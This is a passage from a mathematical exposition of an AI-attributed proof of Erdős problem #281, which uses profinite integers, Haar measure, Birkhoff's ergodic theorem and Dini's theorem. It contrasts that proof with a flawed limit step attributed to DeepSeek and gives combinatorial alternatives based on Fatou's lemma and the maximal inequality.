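DeepSeek's limit step fails because the density of an infinite intersection need not equal the limit of the densities of the finite intersections. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof removes the same classes from the profinite integers, a larger set that contains the ordinary integers. This set has a measure of size for which the limit step is valid.

### Consistent systems of remainders

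An ordinary integer has a remainder modulo every n, and these remainders constrain one another. For example, an integer that leaves 7 on division by 12 must leave 1 on division by 6 and 3 on division by 4. A profinite integer is a system of remainders, one for each modulus n = 1, 2, 3, …, such that whenever m divides n, dividing the remainder modulo n by m leaves the remainder modulo m. We add two profinite integers by adding their remainders modulo each n.

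Every ordinary integer gives such a system. The integer 7 has remainder 1 modulo 2, 1 modulo 3, 3 modulo 4, and so on, and remainder 7 modulo every n above 7. The integer −1 has remainder n − 1 modulo every n. Different integers give different systems, because their remainders differ modulo any number larger than the distance between them.

Other systems do not come from any integer. Let z have remainder (4ⁱ − 1)/3 modulo 4ⁱ, which gives 1, 5, 21 and 85 modulo 4, 16, 64 and 256. These remainders are consistent because each is the previous one plus the previous modulus (21 = 5 + 16). Let z also have remainder 0 modulo every odd number. Any other modulus is a power of 2 times an odd number, so the Chinese remainder theorem gives exactly one possible remainder. For instance, z has remainder 1 modulo 4 and 0 modulo 3, so its remainder modulo 12 is 9.

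No integer has all these remainders. Only 0 is divisible by every odd number, because a nonzero integer has no divisors larger than its absolute value, and 0 does not have remainder 1 modulo 4, as z does. But for any finite list of moduli, some ordinary integer has the same remainders as z. For example, z has remainder 45 modulo 120, so 45 and z have the same remainder modulo every divisor of 120. Similarly, 405 matches z modulo every divisor of 720.

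*Profinite Fibonacci numbers* (Lenstra, 2005) gives a more concrete description. We can write every positive integer as c₁·1! + c₂·2! + c₃·3! + …, where each digit cᵢ is between 0 and i. For example, 25 = 4! + 1!, so its digits, written from right to left, are 1001. If we let the digits continue forever to the left, we get exactly the profinite integers. The first k − 1 digits determine the remainder modulo k! and vice versa, and since n divides n!, these remainders determine the remainder modulo every n. Positive integers have finitely many nonzero digits. Negative integers have cᵢ = i from some point on, and −1 has cᵢ = i everywhere. The number z is written …31311, since 45 = 1 + 2 + 3·6 + 24 and 405 = 45 + 3·120.

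The profinite integers are compact, which here means that if infinitely many residue classes cover all of them, finitely many of those classes already do. Suppose instead that no finite number of the classes is enough. Then, as in the walk through the tree of choices, we can pick digits c₁, c₂, c₃, … one at a time so that, at every step, no finite number of the classes covers all the profinite integers that start with the digits picked so far. These digits make up a profinite integer x, which lies in one of the classes, say b mod n. The first n − 1 digits determine the remainder modulo n, so this class alone covers every profinite integer that starts with the same n − 1 digits as x, which contradicts the choice of the digits.

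Profinite integers record remainders for all moduli, not only n₁, n₂, …, and their definition excludes inconsistent combinations. In *Sarnak's program for Erdős sieves. Part II*, Araújo (2026) keeps only the remainders modulo n₁, n₂, …, but those moduli are pairwise coprime, so every combination is possible. When moduli share factors, some combinations are impossible; for example, no integer has remainder 1 modulo 4 and remainder 0 modulo 6.

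### Haar measure

Haar measure, written μ, assigns a size between 0 and 1 to sets of profinite integers. The residue class a mod n now means all profinite integers with the same remainder as a modulo n, and its measure is 1/n.

To see that there is such a measure, we can use a map that Lenstra uses for drawing graphs. It sends the profinite integer with digits c₁, c₂, c₃, … to the number

c₁/2! + c₂/3! + c₃/4! + …

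between 0 and 1. The first digit determines which half of the interval this point is in, the second digit which third of that half, the third digit which quarter of that third, and so on. Fixing the first k − 1 digits therefore fixes an interval of length 1/k!. The Haar measure of a set is the total length of its image. For example, a multiple of 3 has remainder 0 or 3 modulo 6, so its first two digits are 0, 0 or 1, 1. These give the intervals from 0 to 1/6 and from 2/3 to 5/6, whose total length is 1/3. In general, a class modulo n consists of n!/n of the classes modulo n!, each of length 1/n!, so its length is 1/n.

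Some pairs of profinite integers map to the same point, just as the decimals 0.0999… and 0.1 represent the same number. For example, 1 and −2 both map to 1/2. This happens at only countably many points, which have total length 0.

Measure inherits countable additivity from length, which means that if infinitely many sets S₁, S₂, … do not overlap, the measure of their union is the sum of their measures. Density is not countably additive, because each positive integer on its own has density 0, but the set of all positive integers has density 1.

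Haar measure is also shift-invariant. Adding a fixed profinite integer t to everything in a class a mod n gives the class a + t mod n, which also has measure 1/n. All the sets in the proof are built from residue classes by countable unions, intersections and complements, so shifting does not change their measure. Conversely, Demangos and Longhi (2020) derive the value 1/n from shift invariance in *Densities on Dedekind domains, completions and Haar measure*. The n classes modulo n are shifts of one another, so they have equal measure. They do not overlap and together make up all the profinite integers, so each has measure 1/n.

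The ordinary integers together have measure 0, by countable additivity, because there are countably many of them and each has measure 0. Any single profinite integer has measure 0 because, for every n, it lies in a class modulo n, which has measure 1/n. In terms of digits, μ describes a random profinite integer whose digits cᵢ are independent, each equally likely to be any of 0, 1, …, i. The probability that the digits from some point on are all 0, or all take their largest value, is 0.

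The ordinary integers have no shift-invariant measure of total size 1, because every integer would have the same measure, and infinitely many equal measures add up to either 0 or infinity. This problem doesn't arise for the profinite integers, because they are uncountable.

### Measuring what the classes leave

For a choice a, let Cₖ(a) be the set of profinite integers that avoid the first k classes, and let C(a) be the set of those that avoid all of them. The positive integers in Cₖ(a) form the finite-stage uncovered set Uₖ(a), and those in C(a) form U(a).

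At each finite stage, measure and density agree:

μ(Cₖ(a)) = d(Uₖ(a)).

To prove this, let L again be the least common multiple of n₁, …, nₖ. Whether a profinite integer avoids the first k classes depends only on its remainder modulo L, and the allowed remainders are the same as for ordinary integers. If s remainders are allowed, then Cₖ(a) consists of s classes modulo L and has measure s/L, which is also the density of Uₖ(a).

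This way of measuring sets of integers is old. Demangos and Longhi trace it to a paper by Buck, who probably did not know about the profinite integers. They list later versions by Novoselov, by Ekedahl, by Poonen and Stoll, and by Kubota and Sugita, most of whom were apparently unaware of the earlier work.

The infinite stage is where measure helps. The sets C₁(a), C₂(a), … decrease, and their intersection is C(a). A profinite integer that is in Cₖ(a) but not in C(a) has a first class that removes it, at some stage j > k. Let rⱼ be the measure of what stage j removes for the first time. By countable additivity,

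μ(Cₖ(a)) − μ(C(a)) = rₖ₊₁ + rₖ₊₂ + … .

The numbers rⱼ add up to at most 1, so the sum on the right tends to 0 as k grows. The measures μ(Cₖ(a)) therefore decrease to μ(C(a)) for every choice a. The argument needs no assumption about the moduli. The sum of their reciprocals can be infinite, as it must be under the hypothesis of #281, because rⱼ measures only what the earlier classes leave uncovered.

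DeepSeek's limit step is therefore correct for the sets Cₖ(a). If they all have measure at least ε, then so does C(a). For the prime moduli and the zero choice, C(0) is the set of profinite integers that no prime divides. Its measure is the limit of (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5)…, which is 0. The only positive integer in C(0) is 1, but the set is uncountable because we can pick any nonzero remainder modulo each prime independently.

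### Positive measure without any integers

The hypothesis of #281, however, is about U(a), which contains only ordinary integers, and the set of all ordinary integers has measure 0. U(a) can therefore be empty even when C(a) is large. This happens for the choice i mod 4ⁱ, where C(a) has measure at least 2/3.

Demangos and Longhi give a construction that removes the negative integers and 0 as well. List all the integers as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … and remove the i-th one together with its whole class modulo 1000ⁱ. The first classes are

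0 mod 1000, 1 mod 1000², −1 mod 1000³, 2 mod 1000⁴.

The classes' measures add up to 1/1000 + 1/1000² + … = 1/999, so C(a) has measure at least 998/999. But every ordinary integer lies in its own class, so C(a) contains no ordinary integers.

The profinite integer z from above survives. It has remainder 0 modulo 125ⁱ, so it could lie in the i-th class only if 125ⁱ divided the i-th integer on the list. That integer is much smaller than 125ⁱ in absolute value, so it would have to be 0. But the class of 0 is 0 mod 1000, which contains only even numbers, and z is odd. The integers 45 and 405, which approximate z, are the 90th and 810th on the list, so the 90th and 810th classes remove them. The same happens to every other integer that approximates z, however closely.

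Ekedahl had claimed in print that any open set of profinite integers, meaning any union of residue classes, has density equal to its measure. Demangos and Longhi refute this with their construction. The union of the classes above has measure at most 1/999, but it contains every integer, so its density is 1.

For every choice a, the upper density of U(a) is at most d(Uₖ(a)) = μ(Cₖ(a)) for every k, and therefore at most μ(C(a)). So if μ(C(a)) is 0, then U(a) has density 0. Proving #281 requires the converse, which can fail for an individual choice.

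Demangos and Longhi prove a criterion for when density and measure agree for general sets of integers, refining an earlier one by Poonen and Stoll. Like Araújo's light-tails condition, it requires the upper density of the integers removed late to tend to 0. Under the hypothesis, U(a) has density 0, so the integers in Uₖ(a) but not in U(a) have the same density as Uₖ(a). The criterion therefore doesn't help here, because it requires d(Uₖ(a)) to tend to 0, which is what we are trying to prove.

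A shift preserves the measure of C(a) but can change U(a) completely. With the squares of the primes as moduli, the zero choice leaves the squarefree numbers, while the choice 1 mod 4, 2 mod 9, 3 mod 25, … leaves no positive integer. Because these moduli are pairwise coprime, some profinite integer t lies in all the classes of the second choice. Shifting C(0) by t gives C(a) for that choice, so both sets have measure 6/π².

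### The two remaining claims

The proof now has to get from the hypothesis, which is about the sets U(a), to a bound on μ(Cₖ(a)) that holds for all choices at once. It does this in two steps, with the sets C(a) in between:

- **Zero measure:** if d(U(a)) = 0 for every choice a, then μ(C(a)) = 0 for every choice a.
- **Uniformity:** if μ(C(a)) = 0 for every choice a, then for every ε > 0 there is a k such that μ(Cₖ(a)) < ε for every choice a.

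Since μ(Cₖ(a)) = d(Uₖ(a)), the end of the uniformity claim is exactly the uniform conclusion of #281.

We cannot prove that μ(C(a)) = 0 from the hypothesis for a alone, since U(a) can be empty while μ(C(a)) is positive. The proof therefore has to apply the hypothesis to other choices, obtained by shifting a.

The uniformity claim also needs a proof, even though μ(Cₖ(a)) decreases to 0 for each a. For example, the powers xᵏ decrease to 0 at every point of 0 ≤ x < 1, but for every k there are points close to 1 where xᵏ is still above 1/2. The proof uses the compactness of the set of all choices to rule out a similar sequence of choices for which the uncovered measure takes longer and longer to fall below ε.

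## GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, part two: the shift and the uniform bound

Okonkwo, in *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, describes the proof as combining Haar measure, a pointwise ergodic theorem and a compactness argument. The proof uses the ergodic theorem for the zero-measure claim and compactness for the uniformity claim.

To prove the zero-measure claim, suppose that C(a) has positive measure for some choice a. We find another choice b for which U(b) has positive density, which contradicts the hypothesis of #281. To get b, we pick a profinite integer x and look at how often x + 1, x + 2, x + 3, … land in C(a).

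### Adding 1 over and over

Let T be the map that sends every profinite integer x to x + 1. Like a car's odometer, T raises the first factorial digit by 1 or, if that digit is already at its maximum, resets it to 0 and carries 1 to the next digit. For example, it sends z, whose digits are …31311, to …31320. Mathematicians call such maps odometers, and *Odometer Based Systems* (2020) collects their basic properties for digits of any sizes.

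The map T preserves Haar measure, because it is a shift. It is also ergodic, which means that any measurable set that T maps onto itself has measure 0 or 1. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that the following holds for every ergodic map T that preserves a measure μ of total size 1:

- for every measurable set E and almost every starting point x, the share of T(x), T²(x), …, Tᴺ(x) that lies in E tends to μ(E) as N grows.

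This is Birkhoff's pointwise ergodic theorem, stated for sets (the general version is about averages of functions). "Almost every" means that the starting points where the statement fails form a set of measure 0.

Without ergodicity, the share of a sequence's points that lie in a set can differ from the set's measure. For example, the map that adds 2 instead of 1 is not ergodic, because it maps the even profinite integers, which have measure 1/2, onto themselves. It keeps even points even and odd points odd, so the share of even points in any sequence is 1 or 0 rather than 1/2.

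Adding 1 leaves no such set. Suppose T maps E onto itself, and fix a modulus n. Then T moves the part of E inside the class b mod n onto the part inside b + 1 mod n, so the n parts all have the same measure, μ(E)/n. In other words, E fills the same proportion μ(E) of every residue class. If D is a finite union of residue classes, we can write them all with one common modulus, so E also fills the proportion μ(E) of D:

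μ(E ∩ D) = μ(E)·μ(D).

For any δ > 0, some such union D differs from E only on a set of measure less than δ, just as finitely many intervals can approximate a measurable set of real numbers. Then μ(E ∩ D) and μ(D) are both within δ of μ(E), so μ(E) is within 2δ of μ(E)². Since δ can be arbitrarily small, μ(E) = μ(E)², so μ(E) is 0 or 1.

*𝔅-free integers in number fields and dynamics* (2015) proves a version of this for number fields, using characters. On the profinite integers, the characters are the functions e^(2πirx/n). Adding 1 to x multiplies such a function by e^(2πir/n), which equals 1 only if n divides r, and then the function is constant. Every square-integrable function is a sum of characters, so if T leaves a square-integrable function unchanged, its sum contains only the constant term.

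We do not need Birkhoff's theorem when E is one of the finite-stage sets Cₖ(a). Membership in Cₖ(a) depends only on the remainder modulo L, so the sequence x + 1, x + 2, … lands in it with period L, and the share tends to μ(Cₖ(a)) from every starting point. The full set C(a) has no such period, and the share can tend to something else from some starting points. For example, with the classes i mod 4ⁱ, the sequence that starts at 0 is 1, 2, 3, … and never lands in C(a), although C(a) has measure above 2/3. This is consistent with the theorem because a single point has measure 0.

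### Turning a starting point into a choice

The sum x + m lies in the class aᵢ mod nᵢ exactly when m lies in the class aᵢ − x mod nᵢ. Here x stands for its remainder modulo nᵢ, which every profinite integer has. Define a new choice b by

bᵢ = aᵢ − x mod nᵢ for every i.

Then x + m avoids all the classes of a exactly when m avoids all the classes of b. So the positive integers m for which x + m lies in C(a) are exactly the members of U(b).

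By Birkhoff's theorem, these integers have density μ(C(a)) for almost every x, and we assumed that μ(C(a)) is positive. So there is at least one x whose corresponding choice b gives U(b) positive density. But b picks one residue class for each modulus, so by the hypothesis of #281, U(b) has density 0. This contradiction proves that μ(C(a)) = 0.

The proof needs only one x for which the density of U(b) is not 0. Birkhoff's theorem gives the exact density for almost every x, which is more than the proof needs. Fatou's lemma, a basic fact about integrals, is enough to find such an x.

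The argument needs the hypothesis for every choice because Birkhoff's theorem does not identify a suitable x. We know that almost all of the shifted choices leave positive density, but not which ones, and a itself may not be among them. If we knew only that the zero choice leaves density 0, the argument would give no contradiction, because the shifted choices usually differ from the zero choice.

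Shifting by an ordinary integer would not help either. If x is an integer, then U(b) is U(a) moved by x, apart from finitely many integers near the start, so the two sets have the same density. Take the classes i mod 4ⁱ again, for which U(a) is empty, so any integer shift produces only finitely many survivors. For example, these classes leave 670 of the 1,000 integers from −999 to 0. Shifting by x = −1000 moves those 670 to between 1 and 1,000, but no integers above 1,000 survive, so U(b) has density 0.

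We can group the choices into families, with two choices in the same family if a profinite shift turns one into the other. Within a family, the measure of C(a) is constant, and so are the finite-stage densities, because a shift only moves a periodic set along. With the moduli 4 and 6, the 12 choices that leave density 2/3 form one family and the 12 that leave 7/12 form the other. For pairwise coprime moduli, there is only one family. The density of U(a) can vary within a family, but Birkhoff's theorem shows that almost every member has the density that the measure predicts. DeepSeek's compactness step produces a member of a family whose finite-stage densities stay above ε, but its limit step wrongly assumes that this member is typical.

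### Earlier uses of the same idea

*Minimality of 𝔅-free systems in number fields* (2022) uses the same translation for sets of multiples. It maps each point h of a compact group to the set of g for which h + g is not divisible by any of the moduli. For the ordinary integers, these sets correspond to the family of the zero choice. The proof of #281 also needs the other families, because the hypothesis and the conclusion both concern all choices.

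A theorem of Moody about model sets, which mathematicians use to describe quasicrystals, comes even closer to the zero-measure claim. To build a model set, we take a lattice of points with two coordinates, keep the points whose second coordinate lies in a fixed set called the window, and record their first coordinates. By Moody's theorem, for almost every translate of the lattice, the density of the recorded points equals the density of the lattice times the measure of the window. *Spectrum of weak model sets with Borel windows* (2021) derives a slightly more general version from Birkhoff's theorem. If the lattice consists of the pairs (m, m), with the second m read as a profinite integer, and the window is C(a), then the points recorded after translating the second coordinate by x are exactly the integers in U(b).

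Results about individual sets require more assumptions. For pairwise coprime moduli whose removed shares have a finite sum, Araújo proves that the uncovered set has the predicted density exactly when it is generic. A set is generic if every finite pattern of covered and uncovered integers occurs with the frequency the measure predicts. Because of the shift, the proof of #281 works without determining which individual choices give the predicted density.

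Okonkwo reports that the mathematician Terence Tao saw the argument as a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle that relies more than usual on Birkhoff's theorem. The principle connects sets of integers with measure-preserving maps, and Furstenberg used it in 1977 to prove Szemerédi's theorem, that every set of integers with positive upper density contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. The usual argument starts with a dense set of integers, builds a map and a set of positive measure from it, and proves something about how often that set returns to itself. The proof of #281 instead starts with a set of positive measure and uses Birkhoff's theorem to produce a dense set of integers from it.

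### A shift worked out

The moduli 4ⁱ do not satisfy the hypothesis, but they show what the shift does. Start with aᵢ = i, the choice that leaves no positive integers, and shift by z, whose remainder modulo 4ⁱ is (4ⁱ − 1)/3. The first five classes become:

| i | Old class | Remainder of z | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mod 4 | 1 | 0 mod 4 |
| 2 | 2 mod 16 | 5 | 13 mod 16 |
| 3 | 3 mod 64 | 21 | 46 mod 64 |
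| 4 | 4 mod 256 | 85 | 175 mod 256 |
| 5 | 5 mod 1024 | 341 | 688 mod 1024 |

The old classes remove every integer from 1 to 256, while the new ones leave 171 of them. The new classes leave 669 of the integers from 1 to 1,000.

The difference comes from the first positive member of each class. In the old choice it is i, which is tiny compared with the modulus. In the new choice it is

4ⁱ + i − (4ⁱ − 1)/3,

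which is more than two thirds of 4ⁱ. A class with its first positive member that far out contains at most N/4ⁱ + 1/3 of the integers up to N. It contains none of them if (2/3)·4ⁱ is at least N, so only the classes with i below log₄(3N/2) matter. Adding up over these classes, we find that they remove at most

N/3 + (1/3)·log₄(3N/2)

of the integers up to N. The logarithm is negligible next to N, so the lower density of the new uncovered set is at least 2/3. The old choice has no such bound, because all of its first N classes have a member up to N, and each of those members can add almost 1 to the count.

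Applying the same estimate to only the classes after stage k shows that the share they remove tends to 0 as k grows. The density of U(b) therefore exists and equals μ(C(a)), which is about 0.668.

The ordinary integer 85 has the same remainders as z modulo 4, 16, 64 and 256, so shifting by 85 gives the same first four classes as shifting by z. The fifth class is 944 mod 1024 for 85 and 688 mod 1024 for z. With the shift by 85, the 86th class is 1 mod 4⁸⁶, the 87th is 2 mod 4⁸⁷, and so on, so the shifted classes still remove every positive integer. Using an ordinary integer that agrees with z modulo more powers of 4 only makes this happen later in the sequence.

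The only special thing about z is its simple remainders. If x is random, the class i − x mod 4ⁱ is equally likely to be any of the 4ⁱ classes, so the chance that it has a member up to N is at most N/4ⁱ, which is very small once 4ⁱ is much larger than N. The choice i mod 4ⁱ removes everything only because infinitely many classes have unusually small members, and a random shift breaks this pattern.

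In this example, we could find x by hand because the reciprocals have a finite sum. Birkhoff's theorem does not require this condition, because it applies to C(a) as a whole.

### One k for all choices

By the zero-measure claim, d(Uₖ(a)) tends to 0 for every choice a. So for each a and each ε > 0, the density first falls below ε at some stage k(a). It remains to show that, for fixed ε, k(a) is bounded over all a.

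The products of two primes, 4, 6, 9, 10, …, show how k(a) can vary. Let ε = 0.6. If the classes modulo 4 and 6 do not overlap, they leave a density of 7/12, or about 0.583, so k(a) is 2. If they overlap, they leave 2/3. The class modulo 9 then lowers the density to 21/36 if it does not meet the class modulo 6, so k(a) is 3. If those two classes do meet, the density is 22/36, or about 0.611, which is still above ε. By Rogers's theorem, the first four classes always leave at most 26/45, or about 0.578, the density left by the zero choice. So k(a) is 4 in this last case, and k = 4 works for every choice.

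In general, we need to know that k(a) is bounded over all choices a. The choices form a space whose points are the infinite sequences of classes, one for each modulus. Two choices are close if they agree on many classes before they first differ. For a choice a and a stage k, a block is the set of all choices whose first k classes match those of a. The space is compact, which means that whenever infinitely many blocks cover all choices, finitely many of them already do. The proof for the profinite integers carries over, with classes in place of digits, because there are only finitely many options at each step, a fact that the walk through the tree also used.

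The density of Uₖ(a) depends only on the first k classes, so it has the same value throughout a block at stage k. This makes it a continuous function of a. It also never increases with k. Dini's theorem covers exactly this situation:

- if continuous functions f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ f₃ ≥ … on a compact space tend to 0 at every point, then for every ε > 0 there is one k for which fₖ is below ε at every point.

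To prove the uniform conclusion for fₖ(a) = d(Uₖ(a)), fix ε > 0. For each choice a, pick a stage k(a) at which its density is below ε, and take the block of a at that stage. All choices in this block leave the same density at stage k(a), so that density is below ε for each of them. Every choice lies in its own block, so the blocks cover the whole space, and by compactness finitely many of them already cover it. Let K be the largest of their stages. Any choice lies in one of these blocks, so its density is below ε at some stage up to K. Further classes can only lower the density, so d(U_K(a)) < ε for every choice a.

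In the example with products of two primes, 12 blocks at stage 2, 72 at stage 3 and 360 at stage 4 cover all choices, so the largest stage is 4.

Dini's theorem requires the functions to tend to 0 at every point. Convergence at almost every point would not be enough. For the moduli 2, 4, 6, …, almost every choice leaves density 0, but the zero choice always leaves 1/2. For any N, some choices agree with the zero choice on the first N classes and then bring the density down to 0, so even among choices whose density tends to 0, there is no upper bound on the stage at which it falls below 0.4.

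Measure theory cannot be avoided by applying Dini's theorem directly to the hypothesis. The space of choices is compact, and by the hypothesis the share of 1, …, N that lies in U(a) tends to 0 for every a. But this share can rise as well as fall as N grows, and it is not a continuous function of a, because changing a single class, however late in the sequence, can remove the number 1 from U(a). The finite-stage densities are monotone and continuous, as Dini's theorem requires. Their convergence to 0 is not immediate from the hypothesis, but it follows from the zero-measure claim.

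The compactness argument shows that k exists without estimating it. No bound on k could depend on ε alone. If the moduli are the primes above 1,000, Mertens's theorem implies that bringing the density below 1/2 requires all of them up to about a million, or roughly 78,000 moduli. Starting from larger primes requires even more moduli.

### The whole proof in order

1. Assume the hypothesis of #281, that U(a) has density 0 for every choice a.
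2. For each choice a, μ(Cₖ(a)) = d(Uₖ(a)), and these numbers decrease to μ(C(a)) as k grows.
3. Suppose that μ(C(a)) is positive for some a. By Birkhoff's theorem, there is a profinite integer x for which the positive integers m with x + m in C(a) have density μ(C(a)).
4. These integers form U(b), where bᵢ = aᵢ − x mod nᵢ. The hypothesis for b gives them density 0, a contradiction. So μ(C(a)) = 0 for every choice a.
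5. By steps 2 and 4, d(Uₖ(a)) decreases to 0 for every a. It is a continuous function of a on a compact space, so by Dini's theorem there is, for every ε > 0, one k for which d(Uₖ(a)) < ε whatever the choice a.

According to Okonkwo, Tao identified swapped limits and misordered quantifiers as the main danger in this problem, and was more impressed by GPT-5.2 Pro's avoidance of these errors than by its method.

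The order of two limits matters in this proof. One is in k, the number of classes, and the other is in N, the number of integers counted. Step 2 takes the limit in k for measures, where countable additivity justifies it. Step 3 then takes the limit in N for the complete set C(a). Applying Birkhoff's theorem to each Cₖ(a) separately and then letting k grow would show only that the finite-stage sets Uₖ(b) have densities of at least μ(C(a)). Inferring the same bound for U(b) from this is DeepSeek's false step.

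The order of the quantifiers also matters in step 3. Every choice a has a suitable x, but there need not be one x that suits every choice. With the moduli 4ⁱ, any x fixed in advance fails for the choice aᵢ = x + i mod 4ⁱ, because shifting this choice by x gives the classes i mod 4ⁱ, which leave no positive integer uncovered. The proof therefore picks x only after a.

Birkhoff's theorem also does not control how quickly the shares approach their limit, and the speed can depend on both a and x, but step 4 uses only the value of the limit. The bound that holds for all choices at once comes entirely from step 5, where the functions depend on finitely many classes and decrease with k.

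## The same proof without ergodic theory

Step 3 needs only one profinite integer x for which the shifted choice leaves positive upper density, and we can find one by averaging instead of using Birkhoff's theorem.

### Averaging over all shifts

Fix a choice a and let c = μ(C(a)). For a profinite integer x, let A_N(x) be the share of x + 1, …, x + N that lies in C(a). The shifted choice, with classes aᵢ − x mod nᵢ, leaves the same share of 1, …, N uncovered.

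Shifts preserve Haar measure, so if x is chosen at random according to that measure, x + m has the same distribution as x for any fixed m. Thus x + m lies in C(a) with probability c, and the average of A_N(x) over all x is c for every N.

Suppose c is 0.2. The x with A_N(x) < 0.1 contribute at most 0.1 to the average, so the other x contribute at least 0.1. Since A_N(x) is never above 1, these other x have measure at least 0.1. In general, let G_N be the set of x with A_N(x) ≥ c/2. The same reasoning shows that G_N has measure at least c/2.

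We need a single x that lies in G_N for infinitely many N, and a different x for each N is not enough. Take the classes i mod 4ⁱ again, for which c is about 0.668. For the shift by −1000 discussed above, A_N(−1000) is 0.67 at N = 1,000 but tends to 0 as N grows. Similarly, −N lies in G_N for every large N, but no ordinary integer lies in infinitely many of the sets G_N.

The bound on the measure of G_N solves this problem. Let H_M be the set of x that lie in at least one of G_M, G_(M+1), G_(M+2), … . The sets H_M shrink as M grows, and each has measure at least c/2. By countable additivity, their intersection also has measure at least c/2, so if c is positive, the intersection contains some x. This x lies in G_N for infinitely many N, so shifting a by x gives a choice b for which U(b) has upper density at least c/2. But U(b) has density 0 by the hypothesis of #281, so c must be 0.

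The argument uses only the shift invariance and countable additivity of Haar measure, not ergodicity. Its conclusion is weaker than that of Birkhoff's theorem, since the share of uncovered integers might drop far below c/2 between the good values of N. This is still enough for a contradiction, because the hypothesis rules out any positive upper density.

### Fatou's lemma and its direction

Fatou's lemma gives a slightly better bound with less work. For functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that are never negative, it states:

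- the average over x of lim inf f_N(x) is at most the lim inf of the averages of f_N.

We apply the lemma to 1 − A_N(x), the share of x + 1, …, x + N that lies outside C(a). Its average is 1 − c for every N. Its lim inf at x is 1 minus the lim sup of A_N(x), and this lim sup is the upper density of the set that the shifted choice leaves uncovered. By the lemma, the average of these upper densities over all shifts is at least c. Under the hypothesis of #281 they are all 0, so c = 0.

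Applying the lemma to A_N itself shows only that the lower densities average at most c. That bound would hold even if every shifted choice left density 0, so it cannot produce a contradiction. The two sides of Fatou's inequality can differ substantially. For example, let f_N be 1 on the even profinite integers and 0 on the odd ones when N is even, and the other way round when N is odd. Every f_N has average 1/2, but at every point the lim inf is 0 and the lim sup is 1.

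The switch to 1 − A_N works because A_N is at most 1. Without such a bound, functions can keep the same average while tending to 0 almost everywhere. For example, let f_N equal N! on the multiples of N! and 0 elsewhere. The multiples of N! have measure 1/N!, so the average is always 1. But 0 is the only profinite integer that is a multiple of N! for infinitely many N, so f_N(x) tends to 0 at every other x.

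The direction of the inequality confused some people checking the original proof. According to Okonkwo, a researcher ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the argument repeatedly, and the model flagged one gap, in the second step, which it proposed to avoid with Fatou's lemma. Tao, who had just taught a graduate course in measure theory, objected that the lemma was being used in the wrong direction, a mistake he had seen many times. But the model had applied it to the complement, where the direction is right.

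### The maximal inequality on a circle

Okonkwo reports that, to check GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, Tao also translated it into combinatorial language, replacing Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality. The version below is one such translation, and Tao's details may differ. It uses neither Haar measure nor profinite integers.

Arrange L positions in a circle and mark some of them. Fix a number λ between 0 and 1. Call a position x bad if, for some N, at least a share λ of the next N positions x + 1, …, x + N are marked. The inequality says:

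- the number of bad positions is at most the number of marked positions divided by λ.

For example, suppose that one of ten positions is marked and λ is 1/3. The three positions just before the marked one are bad, because one of the next three positions is marked. From any other position, the marked share never reaches 1/3. So exactly three positions are bad, the most that the inequality allows.

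To prove it, we walk around the circle many times. From a position that is not bad, we step to the next one. From a bad position x, we choose an N for which at least λN of the positions x, …, x + N − 1 are marked, and jump to x + N. The jump passes at most N bad positions and at least λN marked ones. Every bad position we pass belongs to some jump, and no two jumps count the same mark on the same lap. So over many laps, we pass at most 1/λ times as many bad positions as marked ones. The last jump may end partway around the circle, but its effect on the count per lap vanishes as the number of laps grows.

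For a single N, the bound follows from averaging, as in the argument for G_N. The maximal inequality is stronger because it covers all N at once, so a position that is not bad has few marks ahead of it at every distance.

Casselman (2020), in *The Hardy-Littlewood maximal inequality (discrete version)*, traces the discrete inequality to a 1930 paper by Hardy and Littlewood, who used it as a preliminary to the better-known continuous version. The argument that moves from one interval to the next does not carry over directly to higher dimensions. Tao's lecture notes on the inequality give one proof with balls and another with dyadic cubes, which are easier to handle because any two that overlap are nested.

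Using this inequality instead of Birkhoff's theorem amounts to using an ingredient of the theorem's proof directly. *The Birkhoff & Maximal Ergodic Theorems* derives the same bound for every measure-preserving map and presents the maximal theorem behind it as the key to Birkhoff's theorem. The bound on the circle is the special case where the map moves each position to the next. *Maximal Multilinear Operators* describes the Hardy–Littlewood inequality as necessary for Birkhoff's theorem.

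### Finding good shifts and passing to a limit

Suppose the uniform conclusion fails for ε = 0.2. DeepSeek's compactness step gives a choice a for which every Uₖ(a) has density at least 0.2. These densities decrease to a limit, so after some stage K they fall by at most another 0.05.

Take any later stage J, and let L now be the least common multiple of n₁, …, n_J. On a circle of L positions, mark the remainders modulo L of the integers that the first K classes leave but the next J − K remove. At most 5 per cent of the positions are marked. By the maximal inequality with λ = 0.1, at most half of the L positions are bad, so we can pick an integer x whose position is not bad. For every N, the next J − K classes then remove fewer than N/10 of the integers among x + 1, …, x + N that the first K classes leave.

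The first K classes leave a periodic set of density at least 0.2, so for some N₀ they leave at least 19 per cent of any N ≥ N₀ consecutive integers. This N₀ depends on the first K moduli but not on J or x. Subtracting the later removals shows that the first J classes leave at least 9 per cent of x + 1, …, x + N for every N ≥ N₀.

We shift all the classes of a by x and call the resulting choice b(J). Its first J classes leave at least 9 per cent of 1, …, N uncovered for every N ≥ N₀. We do this for every J > K and then find a limit of the choices b(J), again by walking down a tree. Infinitely many of the b(J) have the same class modulo n₁, infinitely many of those have the same class modulo n₂, and so on. These classes form a choice b, and for every k, b(J) has the same first k classes as b for infinitely many J.

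It remains to check that b leaves enough integers. Fix N ≥ N₀. Since there are only finitely many integers up to N, we can choose k so that the first k classes of b remove every integer up to N that b removes. Pick a J ≥ k for which b(J) has the same first k classes as b. The first J classes of b(J) then remove all of these integers too, and still leave at least 9 per cent of the integers up to N. So b also leaves at least 9 per cent. Since this holds for every N ≥ N₀, the lower density of U(b) is at least 0.09, which contradicts the hypothesis of #281.

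The maximal inequality gives shifts for which the late classes remove only a small proportion of the integers at every scale, so we can exchange the limits in k and N. For the classes i mod 4ⁱ, the shift x = 0 is bad once J is large, because the first K classes leave about two thirds of the integers 1, …, J and the later classes remove all of those.

This version gives more than the averaging argument in one respect, since it bounds the lower density of U(b) from below, not just the upper density. By starting from a later K and using a smaller λ, we can bring this bound as close as we like to the limit of the densities of Uₖ(a).

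### Why Furstenberg's principle needs an extra step here

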